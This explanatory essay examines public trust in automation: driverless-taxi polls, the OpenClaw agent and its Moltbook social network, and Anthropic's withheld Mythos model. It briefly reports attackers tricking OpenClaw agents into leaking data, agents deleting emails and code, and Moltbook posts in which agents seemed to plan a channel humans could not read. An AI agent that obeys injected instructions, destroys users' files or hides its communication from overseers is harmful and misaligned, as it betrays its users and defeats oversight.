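Surveys usually find that people who have ridden in a driverless taxi are much more confident in the technology than people who haven't. This difference may reflect who chooses to ride rather than an effect of the ride itself, since people who already trust the technology are the most likely to try it.

Self-selection like this can create a large gap in trust between riders and non-riders, even if riding changes nobody's mind. Suppose that 200 of a town's 1,000 residents trust driverless taxis and 800 do not. If half of the first group and 5% of the second try one, the riders are 100 people who trust the taxis and 40 who don't, so 71% of riders trust them. Among the 860 people who have never ridden, 100 trust them, or 12%.

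Asking the same people before and after their first ride removes most of this problem, but people who volunteer for a trial are probably more open to being reassured, and someone who has just accepted a free ride may want to sound pleased. The best design would offer rides to a random half of a large group and later question everyone, including those who declined.

The large American polls don't do this, but they show how opinion has changed while driverless taxis have spread. In *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) found that drivers became less comfortable with fully automated taxis and private cars over those years, and more comfortable with fully automated trains. Some households answered in several years, so the researchers could have looked for people who took a first ride between surveys. The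 AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, which published the work, explains that they instead kept one randomly chosen response from each household, which suits a study of national trends.

Knowing more about the technology hasn't made people more confident in it either. The research company J.D. Power found that 58% of Americans could correctly define full automation in 2026, up from 43% two years earlier, but its confidence index stayed at 39 out of 100 (Tarantas News, *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in*, 2026). This is more evidence against the familiarity hypothesis from the nanotechnology debate, at least for familiarity that comes from reading and hearing about something.

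These trends are weak evidence of the effect of a ride, because most people have never taken one. If 5% of drivers had taken a ride, and it had raised the share of them who trust the technology by 50 percentage points, the national figure would have risen by only 2.5 points. Other influences could easily hide such a small rise.

Many people are still reluctant to ride in driverless cars. eDriving (2025) reports that in a 2025 survey by AAA, the American motoring association, 74% of drivers had heard of driverless taxis, but 53% said they wouldn't choose to ride in one. Pew Research Center (2026) found that in February 2026, 71% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, including 43% who would be "not at all" comfortable. Only 7% would be extremely or very comfortable.

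### After the Uber and Cruise crashes

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. An employee was behind the wheel to take over if necessary. AAA had already been asking Americans whether they were afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car, so its surveys allow a rough comparison of that fear before and after the crash.

| AAA survey | Afraid to ride |
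|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018, after the Uber crash | 73% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| Early 2023 | 68% |
| 2025 | 61% |

The first figure comes from Fortune (2017), and the next two come from Hawkins's *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*. The 2022 and 2023 figures come from CarList's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise*, and the last comes from InsideEVs.

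Fear rose by 10 points after the Uber crash, as we would expect if people took it as a warning about the whole technology. The 2025 survey had 888 respondents, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 5 points between two polls of that size. But fear had fallen by 15 points during 2017, and even after the crash it was lower than at the start of that year. Other crashes were also in the news. A Tesla driver died in California the same month with Autopilot on, and Hawkins attributes the change to several crashes. The poll can't show how much of the change came from a death caused by a test car and how much from the death of a driver using a Level 2 system, and many respondents probably didn't distinguish between the two.

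In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Later that month, California suspended Cruise's permit to run cars without a driver.

National opinion barely changed after the Cruise crash. In AAA's survey in early 2023, before the crash, 9% of drivers said they trusted self-driving cars. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that the figure was 9% again in 2024 and 13% in 2025. Trust was already so low that it had little room to fall. Fear had risen from 55% to 68% before the crash, so anyone who compared only 2022 with 2024 could easily have blamed the crash for the rise.

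Driverless taxis look much safer than these polls might suggest. Researchers at Waymo, the largest American operator, reported that its cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. That distance is too short to say much about deaths alone, because human drivers in the United States kill somewhat more than one person per 100 million miles. We also can't judge the safety of Waymo's competitors from its record. Claims Journal reported that in October 2026 Tesla faced an investigation into a claim that its driverless taxis were speeding in school zones.

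If Waymo's figures are about right, people who avoid its taxis and drive themselves are probably taking the greater risk. They may still have reasons that a crash rate doesn't cover, since a driver can slow down in the rain or stay at home when tired, while a passenger has to rely on the company. In J.D. Power's 2026 survey, six in ten people said concern for their safety kept them out of driverless cars, so knowing more about the safety record might persuade some of them.

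### Feeling safe and driving safely

The danger of a Level 2 car depends on the driver as well as the machine, so a reassuring name could make the same car more dangerous. Suppose that a system makes 1,000 dangerous mistakes per million miles, of which attentive drivers leave 10 uncorrected and inattentive drivers leave 200. If 33% of drivers are inattentive, about 73 mistakes per million miles go uncorrected. If changing only the name raises that share to 48%, the number rises by almost 40%, to about 101.

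The two percentages come from Teoh's IIHS survey, but the rest of the example is invented. It is surely too pessimistic, because it assumes that everyone who thinks they can let go of the wheel also stops paying attention. The survey measured what people thought was safe, and most respondents had never driven a car with such a system. Owners also see warnings in the car and learn from its mistakes.

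Some evidence suggests that real drivers rely on these systems too much. IIHS describes three fatal Tesla crashes between 2016 and 2019 in which Autopilot was on and the driver's hands were not detected on the wheel, despite a clear instruction in Tesla's manual to keep them there. These cases show that some drivers missed or ignored the instruction, but they can't show that a plainer name would have saved anyone.

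The simulator study might have provided better evidence, because Waytz and colleagues also measured how long people looked away from the road. But people in both self-driving groups did so less than 3% of the time, so the groups could hardly have differed. Twelve minutes in a laboratory is also a poor guide to how drivers behave after months of commuting, when they have had time to get bored.

Many AI agents are closer to a Level 2 car, which the driver must supervise, than to a driverless taxi. If an agent asks its user to approve each payment, this protects the user only if they read the request. A friendly name and voice might make a nervous person more willing to try such an agent, but also more likely to click "approve" without looking.

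## OpenClaw: a playful agent that people installed themselves

OpenClaw is a free AI agent with a cartoon lobster as its mascot. In early 2026 many people gave it access to their email, files and accounts, even though its creator joked openly about how unsafe that was. The funny lobster may have made it seem less dangerous, but OpenClaw was also useful, fashionable and optional, which could also explain why people installed it. Yet the same software frightened people within days, when its agents appeared on a social network of their own.

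### A lobster with three names

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, under the name Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's AI model Claude. The agent has no AI model of its own. Gordon (2026) explains in *‘Raise a lobster’* that the user picks a model from an AI company, and OpenClaw supplies the memory, the connections to other software and the instructions for splitting a goal into smaller tasks. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and takes orders through ordinary chat apps.

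Anthropic objected to the name because of its trademark. On 27 January 2026 Steinberger changed it to Moltbot, since lobsters moult to grow, and on 30 January he changed it again to OpenClaw. He kept the lobster each time. The project became hugely popular around the same time, so we can't tell whether any of the names made a difference.

GitHub users can give a project a star, which works roughly like a bookmark. United Nations University's *The lobster in the machine* reports that OpenClaw collected 60,000 stars in 72 hours. It had over 114,000 by 30 January, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026), and more than 370,000 by August, according to Ma, Yang and colleagues' *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026). On 1 September, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *龙虾之父，困在了龙虾里* (2026) that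 weekly downloads had peaked above 1.5 million in mid-March and later fallen back to their level before the boom. These figures don't show how many people used OpenClaw. People can star a program without installing it, and one person could download OpenClaw many times because for months the developers released a new version about every two days.

OpenClaw was presented with jokes about its danger. The project's own history introduces Steinberger with "Gave a lobster shell access. May regret this." Shell access lets a program run commands on a computer. The same page quotes him on "security by trusting a lobster" and lists world domination as a "stretch goal". Disney's film about the atom portrayed it as a dangerous genie that people could bring under control, whereas in these jokes the lobster may not be under control at all. Some readers may have taken the jokes as a frank warning and others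 as a sign that nobody needed to worry. No experiment has tested which reaction is more common.

According to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, users added to the agent's character by choosing its name, its personality (such as "robot" or "ghost in the machine") and its "vibe", which could be "warm" or "chaotic". The magazine's reporter named his agent Cy, and a friend of his named theirs Samantha.

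### "Raising a lobster" in China

One Friday in March, nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have the company's engineers install OpenClaw on their laptops. Gordon reports that the crowd included students, retirees and office workers. Chinese users called this "raising a lobster", a phrase that Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) traces to the logo. The phrase describes the software as a small animal in its owner's care, which might make it seem easy to control. Users came up with the phrase, not Steinberger, so a company doesn't fully decide how its product is presented.

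The authorities gave mixed signals. One district of Shenzhen offered grants of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) to one-person companies, and the city of Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for breakthroughs in robotics and industry that used OpenClaw. That same month, state agencies and state-owned companies were warned not to install OpenClaw on work devices. Kalyani writes in *Raising a Lobster* that China had overtaken the United States in total adoption despite the government's caution.

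The craze was short. By early April, Global Voices reported, many people had found that setting up an agent took too much time, skill and money. Engineers who had charged to install OpenClaw began removing it and recovering files it had accidentally deleted, according to the Taipei Times (2026). By September, the United States had more copies running than China. *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) attributes the decline largely to the difficult set-up and the cost of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. The lobster stayed the same from March to September, so it can't explain why people lost interest.

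### What users gave it access to

People used OpenClaw to send emails, summarise their inboxes, manage their calendars and check in for flights. The friend with the agent called Samantha planned to give it a prepaid card with a $100 limit. One Reddit user was arranging a phone number and a debit card for their agent. To do these jobs, the agent can install programs and change files without anyone watching.

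Some of this access caused harm. Gordon writes that attackers tricked OpenClaw agents into uploading financial information and other sensitive data, and that other agents deleted emails and code. The security company Trend Micro says in *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* that badly configured copies and unchecked add-ons exposed millions of records, including private messages and login details. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) cites an evaluation that found security flaws in about 26% of the tools contributed by OpenClaw's community.

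Ma and colleagues studied how users wrote about the agent. They collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April and used a language model to find and label 73,093 first-person accounts. By their figures, about 7,200 of these (one in ten) were mainly about what the agent could access, a category that covers privacy and security. Of the 44,767 accounts that mentioned a consequence of using the agent, 1,026 (2.3%) were mainly about harm that had happened or that the writer clearly expected. When the researchers closely read a sample of those, they found people describing access they had granted rather than damage they had suffered.

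That 2.3% doesn't measure how many users saw a risk, because each post received only one label for its consequence. A complaint about a large bill that briefly mentioned privacy would probably count under cost. People too worried to install OpenClaw also had no first-person account to give. Still, the figure suggests that danger was not what users most wanted to discuss in public.

### Liking, choice, familiarity and control

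We can score the launch on four of the qualities from the rating studies. The scores below are our own judgments, because nobody asked the public to rate OpenClaw on those scales.

| Quality | Reasons for a user to see less risk | Reasons to see more | Likely effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affect | Cartoon lobster, jokes, a name and "vibe" that the user picks | The jokes are about danger | Less risk |
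| Voluntariness | Users install it and decide what to connect | Their contacts and colleagues have no say | Less risk |
| Familiarity | It replies in WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack | The technology is new, and most of its work is out of sight | Unclear |
| Control | It runs on the user's own machine, under the user's own rules | It can act for hours without asking | Less risk, perhaps wrongly |

As with the labelled tomato purée, nobody had to have OpenClaw, so the risk was highly voluntary, but only for the person who installed it. Trend Micro cites a report that one in five organisations had OpenClaw running without their IT department's approval, which exposed colleagues to a risk that neither they nor their employer had accepted.

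People knew the chat apps but not the dangers of an agent that reads and answers messages in them, and using the agent may not teach them those dangers. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a trial in which ten people without technical training tried a safety guide. Their average score for risk awareness fell slightly, from 3.80 to 3.60. The paper suggests that some of them had replaced an abstract worry with practical knowledge. But two people lowering their answers by one point would account for the whole change, and the trial had no comparison group.

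The gap between impression and reality seems widest when it comes to control. OpenClaw's slogan is "Your assistant. Your machine. Your rules.", and Trend Micro agrees that keeping data on the user's own device gives a strong sense of security and control. But a user who grants the agent broad permissions and leaves it running unattended overnight has very little control over it. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* cites tests in which the agent withstood only 17% of attacks when no person had to approve its actions. With human approval, the rate was between 19% and 92%, so an approval step can help a great deal or hardly at all.

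Users also found it tiresome to approve the agent's actions. One asked on Reddit how to stop the agent from requesting permission for things they had already told it to do. Ma and colleagues found that people objected less to checking an agent's work afterwards than to answering its questions while it was running. Removing those questions makes the agent more convenient, but the user gives up some of the control that made it reasonable to feel safe.

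### The comparison with ChatGPT agent

Trend Micro compared OpenClaw with ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI product, on the same list of capabilities and found no substantial difference in most categories. If people react very differently to two agents with similar capabilities, presentation might be the reason.

| | ChatGPT agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how to reach a goal | Same level | Same level |
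| Handling images and sound | Better | Weaker |
| Memory | Usually lasts for one session | Lasts from session to session |
| Sending an email | User must approve it | No enforced approval |
| Bank transfers | Blocked | Possible if the user allows them |

However, Trend Micro reports that OpenClaw caused more alarm than ChatGPT agent, the opposite of what we would expect if a cute mascot calmed everyone who saw it. The last three rows show a good reason for the alarm, since an agent that remembers everything and needs no permission can do more damage with the same abilities. Trend Micro attributes the alarm to how fast OpenClaw spread and to users being able to switch off protections that large companies normally build in. The company sells security products, so it has some interest in alarming its readers, but these differences in control are real.

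OpenClaw also seems to have inspired more affection, with queues, memes and pet names. The affection came mostly from users, while the alarm came mostly from security specialists and headline writers. The lobster mascot could have made the agent seem safer to users without affecting the specialists and headline writers, who were looking at permissions. Or it may have had no effect on either group, and users were pleased to have an agent that did more and asked less. The affection is also hard to attribute to the mascot because OpenClaw was free to install, worked inside people's usual chat apps and came from one programmer rather than a large company. To find out how much the presentation mattered, researchers would have to give people the same agent with and without the lobster.

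### Moltbook

On 28 January 2026 Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a site similar to Reddit where OpenClaw agents could post and comment, under a slogan that included the words "welcome to observe" for humans. Within days, people were sharing posts in which agents seemed to propose their own language or a channel that humans couldn't read. The New York Post ran the headline "Bots are plotting humanity's downfall", according to Reason (2026). *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) compares the episode with an earlier scare about Facebook bots and a "secret language".

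Much of the evidence for a plot turned out to be poor. Reason reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, looked into the most widely shared posts. He found that one, which proposed private communication, may never have existed, and that two others came from accounts whose human owners were marketing AI messaging apps. MIT Technology Review found that people posing as agents had written some of the most popular posts, and called the whole episode "AI theatre", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Moltbook's Episode Turns Out To Be Theatrics*. In *On Moltbook*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes an expert who said that people set up the agents, prompted them and directed what they published.

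The size of the site was misleading too. Moltbook claimed more than 1.5 million agents, but the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 points out that one person could register many of them. In ArtReview, Santiago Cortes cites security researchers who counted about 17,000 human operators. If both figures are right, each operator had almost 90 agents on average.

Leaked keys were a real and better-documented danger on Moltbook than a conspiracy or a secret language, but they are much less frightening to read about. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Wiz found that the site left private data visible, including the keys that programs use to log in to other services. Willison worried that anyone who took over the site could reach every agent on it, because the agents regularly fetched new instructions from it.

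The rating studies suggest why agents that seemed charming in a chat window could seem frightening on Moltbook. In a chat, an owner gives an order and sees a reply, but on Moltbook large numbers of agents appeared to act on their own initiative while humans could only watch. That makes the risk seem uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic, two qualities associated with dread. It also makes the risk seem poorly understood, which is part of the unknown factor. The posts also had high signal value because people took them as a warning of what agents would do next, even though the agents' posts about a language had not harmed anyone.

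This contrast is only suggestive. OpenClaw's users had chosen it and many of the people alarmed by Moltbook probably hadn't, so the people differed as well as the settings. The content differed too, and an agent that writes about hiding from humans is more worrying than one that sorts email, whatever the setting. Not everyone was alarmed, either. Willison thought browsing the site was "so much fun". But the episode does show that playful branding is not enough to prevent fear. Moltbook prompted headlines about the end of humanity even though it was named after the moulting lobster and its forums were called "submolts", one of them "blesstheirhearts".

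### Experiments on cute design

Baby schema is psychologists' term for the features that make infants look cute, such as a large head, large eyes and chubby cheeks (Perugia, Ankersmit and colleagues, 2026, *The 'Aww' Factor*). A lobster has few of these features, and Steinberger's project rejected some baby lobsters as "too cute" when it tried out new icons. Experiments on baby-like design are therefore only an approximate guide to OpenClaw.

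*Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) reports three experiments with Chinese university students. Each student read about a decision-maker in a control room who could divert a runaway trolley, killing one person to save five, and estimated the chance that the decision-maker would do it. The researchers randomly gave the decision-maker a childlike or ordinary name, a baby-like or mature face, or, in the last experiment, a cute or less cute picture representing an AI. The table gives the average estimates, adjusted for what the students said they would do themselves.

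| What varied | Students | Cute or childlike version | Other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name (Liu Guoguo or Liu Guo) | 205 | 59.6% | 69.3% |
| Human face | 307 | 55.1% | 67.9% |
| Picture of the AI | 346 | 62.8% | 71.8% |

Students thought the cute AI was less likely to kill someone deliberately, by 9 percentage points, though the picture gave no information about how it worked. They also rated it as warmer (4.56 out of 7, compared with 3.70), but their ratings of its competence didn't reliably differ. Warmth doesn't explain why they thought it was less likely to kill, because students who rated the AI as warmer expected it to be slightly *more* willing to divert the trolley.

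The students never rated risk, and in this dilemma a decision-maker who does nothing lets five people die, so the result doesn't prove that cute agents seem safer. Zhang and Liu acknowledge that people may have seen the cute AI as passive rather than harmless. Nobody has tested whether this distinction matters for an email agent, but the two impressions might have similar effects, since a user who expects the agent to be timid won't expect it to delete an inbox.

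*Rethinking conversation styles of chatbots from the customer perspective*, an experiment on online shopping, came closer to measuring perceived risk. Its 320 participants dealt with a chatbot that was either warm or cold and either competent or incompetent. Those with a warm chatbot saw less risk, but the chatbot's competence did not have this effect. That is troubling if it holds more widely, because competence is a much better reason than warmth to feel safe. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), an experiment with 1,256 people, likewise found that a human-like design lowered perceived risk indirectly, by increasing trust. Neither experiment tested cuteness, and the risk of a bad purchase is much smaller than the risk of giving an agent one's passwords.

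Other studies of cute assistants measured what people would buy or forgive. In *The cuter, the better?*, a study with 284 responses, people who found a voice assistant cuter were more inclined to buy it, though the link was weaker among those who saw a high risk that it would fail. If agents are similar, a mascot would have the least influence on people who are already worried. *Does a cute artificial intelligence assistant soften the blow?* (2021) describes laboratory experiments on whether a cute appearance, voice or writing style makes customers more tolerant of an assistant's mistakes. Zhang and Liu cite several earlier studies in which people forgave cute assistants more readily. People who forgive an unsafe agent's failures could keep using it even if its cuteness never changed how risky they thought it was.

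A playful agent might also stop people from thinking about risk at all. Researchers at Penn State found that the back-and-forth of a chatbot conversation can be so engaging that users forget to be careful with private information. Someone who forgets in this way hasn't judged the risk to be low, and might well give a sensible answer about it in a survey.

### Other reasons for installing it

The simplest alternative explanation is that OpenClaw was useful. A 60-year-old retired electronics worker in Beijing told Reuters that it "can actually help you accomplish many practical things" (*OpenClaw Craze Turns Ordinary Chinese into 'Lobster' Farmers*, 2026). Reddit users often said it had freed them from doing work themselves.

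*Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition-Affect-Conation Framework* (Du, 2026) reports a survey of 436 people who had used OpenClaw, and its results support this explanation. Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Their attitude to the agent averaged 3.87 and their perceived risk 3.18, slightly above the midpoint, so on average they liked it without thinking it safe. People who saw more advantages over other tools tended to like the agent more (correlation 0.71), and those who perceived more risk tended to like it less (−0.31).

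The second correlation is in the direction the affect heuristic predicts, but it is weak. Liking accounts for about 10% of the variation in perceived risk, and the survey can't show whether people saw less risk because they liked OpenClaw or liked it because they saw less risk. Du didn't ask about the lobster mascot. The survey also left out people who had decided against installing the agent, some of whom may have found the mascot charming but still considered the risk unacceptable.

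Early users may also have been unusually willing to take risks. More than half of Du's respondents were under 30, and 63% were men. In China there was also social pressure, and the Taipei Times attributes much of the hype to fear of missing out. Someone who joins a queue because everyone else has may not consider the risk, even if the product isn't presented playfully.

Many people knowingly accepted the danger. Willison called OpenClaw his "current pick for most likely to result in a Challenger disaster", after the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, and said he had not been brave enough to install it. In the same article he praised the value people were getting from it by "throwing caution to the wind". He clearly enjoyed the project and still judged it very dangerous, which the affect heuristic alone would not predict. Some users bought a separate computer for OpenClaw so that it couldn't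 wreck their main one, but Willison noted that they still connected it to their private email.

OpenClaw's users may have seen it as very risky but acceptable, much as people in the 2013 rating study saw handguns. In that case, the lobster would have made the risk more pleasant to take without making it seem smaller. A survey could test this by asking people shown different versions of the agent how risky it is and which accounts they would connect to it.

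Willison predicted that users would take bigger and bigger risks until something terrible happened. He cited the "normalization of deviance", in which people who break a safety rule and come to no harm gradually stop regarding it as a rule. Ma and colleagues found some support for the predicted increase in risk-taking in the posts they read closely, where satisfied users kept giving their agents more to control.

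## Claude Mythos Preview: a model announced as too dangerous to release

In April 2026, as China's enthusiasm for OpenClaw was fading, the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as too dangerous to release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected organisations could use it to repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

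If a cartoon lobster can make an agent seem safer, an announcement about danger should make one seem riskier. It may also make the product seem more capable and the company more responsible. People who followed the launch disagreed about whether Anthropic's warning was true and whether it was really an advertisement, which are separate questions because an accurate warning can also promote the product.

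### What Anthropic wrote

In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, the company wrote that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of them working as an agent, without human steering. Anthropic described three examples that developers had already fixed:

- A flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.
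- A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.
- Several flaws in Linux, used together, gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had already written the document in April. The code doesn't help attackers, but outsiders can't use it to check how serious the flaw is until the document is released.

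Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use.

Anthropic's announcement said that it did "not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available", but that it eventually wanted its users to have models of this class, once it had safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs. The announcement didn't use the phrase "too dangerous to release". Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* said that "the company says Mythos is too dangerous to release publicly". That is a fair summary of the decision, but it leaves out the plan to release similar models later.

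The alarm came from Anthropic as well as from journalists. The company warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe" if such abilities spread. Its researchers also talked about danger in a launch video, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical document published the same day, was calmer in places. In it, Anthropic concluded that "catastrophic risks remain low" and explained that its safety policy had not required it to withhold the model. This is consistent with the announcement, because the risks listed under that conclusion were chemical and biological weapons, AI systems acting against their developers' intentions, and automated research. The list did not include cyberattacks, the main reason for withholding the model. But Anthropic also called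 it "alarming" that the world seemed on track to develop superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms, so a journalist could have taken either a reassuring or a frightening headline from the document.

### The GPT-2 precedent

OpenAI made a similar announcement in 2019. *Mythical monster* (2026), an article about the Mythos launch, recounts that OpenAI at first declared its text-generating model GPT-2 too dangerous to release. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director and now the head of Anthropic, insisted that the world needed time to prepare. OpenAI released the model in stages, with the full version coming out later that year. *Mythical monster* notes that companies have since released far more powerful models without causing a catastrophe.

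Nine months after the warning, OpenAI acknowledged that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", according to Pritzos in *Between Calls #3*. Jack Clark, who worked on GPT-2 and later co-founded Anthropic, conceded that the team hadn't done enough experiments to justify each of its warnings about misuse.

The years after GPT-2's full release suggest that OpenAI overestimated the danger. They are better evidence than any lack of misuse during the delay, since the delay was supposed to prevent misuse. But Zvi's *Claude Mythos* argues that OpenAI was taking a general precaution because it didn't know what GPT-2 could do, while Anthropic was worried about a specific ability. Anthropic could also point to flaws that other developers had confirmed and fixed. The GPT-2 case is therefore a good reason to ask for evidence about Mythos, but not to assume that the evidence is bad.

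The precedent also affected how people heard the new warning. A reader commenting on one of the AI critic Gary Marcus's articles on Mythos asked whether anyone remembered OpenAI saying something similar about GPT-2.

### The case against the warning

Some critics thought the evidence was too vague. In flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, the security blogger Davi Ottenheimer pointed out that the cybersecurity section of the 244-page system card gave no count of previously unknown flaws, no breakdown by severity and no rate of false positives, meaning reported flaws that turn out to be harmless. Without that rate, readers can't tell how much work it took to separate real flaws from false positives.

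In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus thought the model was probably less dangerous than Anthropic implied, and recommended an analysis by Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on AI and cybersecurity. He also quoted a friend in the field who wanted to know the conditions under which the model had found the flaws and what role people had played.

Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, made his own case:

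- The test was easier than a real attack because the testers had turned off sandboxing, which confines a program so that it can't reach the rest of the computer.
- Models that anyone can download could already do a fair amount of the same work, at least in a simplified form.
- Mythos was only an incremental improvement on other recent models.

In *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, the security expert Bruce Schneier likewise said that many smaller models were just as capable as Mythos. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that early independent tests suggested Mythos was a version of Anthropic's previous model tuned to do better on a handful of benchmarks.

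The point about smaller models depends heavily on how much their task was simplified. Spotting a flaw in a short piece of code someone has already picked out is much easier than finding it among millions of lines.

An evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had early access, gives some support to both sides. Scientific American reports that Mythos completed expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time, and that no model could complete those tasks before April 2025. But the systems it attacked had almost no defences. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this to scoring a goal against the world's worst goalkeeper, though he still called the model "a big deal".

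Other critics focused more on Anthropic's motives. The full headline of *The AI Mythos* (Naureckas, 2026) contains an imagined sales pitch: if we can destroy the world, imagine what we can do for your hedge fund. *Against credulous AI hype* argues that readers should treat documents released with a model as advertising to customers and investors. Newport quotes a commentator who compared Anthropic's launches to Apple's annual iPhone launches, "except here, the product is existential dread".

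David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it frightened governments into passing rules that would burden its competitors. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported the accusation in October 2025, almost six months before the Mythos announcement. Sacks was judging Anthropic's general conduct, so his accusation is little evidence of whether the Mythos warning was true.

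A commercial motive doesn't make a warning false. Anthropic would have had reason to publicise the OpenBSD flaw whether it was trying to protect people, attract customers or both. Some of the people who amplified the warning had motives too. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor who called the announcement "a PR success, if nothing else", told Scientific American that security companies and security managers have a rational incentive to point out how bad a new development could be.

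### The case for the warning

The best argument for withholding Mythos is that attackers could have used it to exploit software flaws before developers could fix them. Zvi argues that releasing it would have given anyone with a credit card new ways into essentially all the world's software, including every major operating system and browser. Developers need time to write fixes, and users need time to install them. When Scientific American wrote about the launch, 99% of the flaws Mythos had found in testing were still unfixed.

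That figure is also a good reason for the vagueness that critics disliked. Publishing every flaw so that outsiders could check Anthropic's claims would also have helped attackers. But a company that was exaggerating would benefit from secrecy too, and Anthropic could have published a false-positive rate without revealing any flaws.

Ingram reports in *Anthropic's new Mythos model* that many people admired the decision, including Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. Marcus also credited Anthropic with "admirable restraint", despite his doubts about the danger. He thought the lesson was that governments shouldn't leave such decisions to individual chief executives.

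Supporters can also point to the decision's cost. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) argues that Anthropic was losing billions in revenue by not releasing the model. A company that gives up a lot of money seems more likely to believe its own warning.

This argument works only if withholding the model cost more than the attention was worth. If a company lost $2 billion in sales by withholding a model and the publicity later earned it $3 billion, it would gain $1 billion even if it had made up the danger, so withholding the model would not be evidence of sincerity. If the publicity were worth only $500 million, the company would lose $1.5 billion by bluffing, and we would have more reason to believe it.

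Nobody outside Anthropic can reliably estimate either side. The lost sales may also have been smaller than they looked, because the company might not have had enough computing power to serve everyone. When Anthropic released a similar model in June, it included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks and planned to restore that access when it had the capacity.

One of Marcus's friends told him it is "impossible to disentangle real concerns from fear mongering" used as marketing. That seems true of the company's motives but too pessimistic about the warning itself, because people can check whether a flaw exists without knowing why a company announced it.

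### One model called Fable and Mythos

On 9 June, two months after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 |
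| Who could use it | Selected organisations | The public | Selected organisations |
| Requests about hacking | Allowed for defensive work | An older model answers them | Allowed for defensive work |
| Price per million tokens read / written | $25 / $125 | $10 / $50 | $10 / $50 |

Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5. If they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy Fable 5's abilities, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously, so they also flagged some harmless requests, but they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

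Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly Anthropic had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, noted that the release came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to go public. An Anthropic manager told her the reason for the release was greater confidence in the safeguards, though the planned share sale could also have been a factor.

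According to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*, Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. But the June release came only two months after the April announcement, and about three and a half months after Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February.

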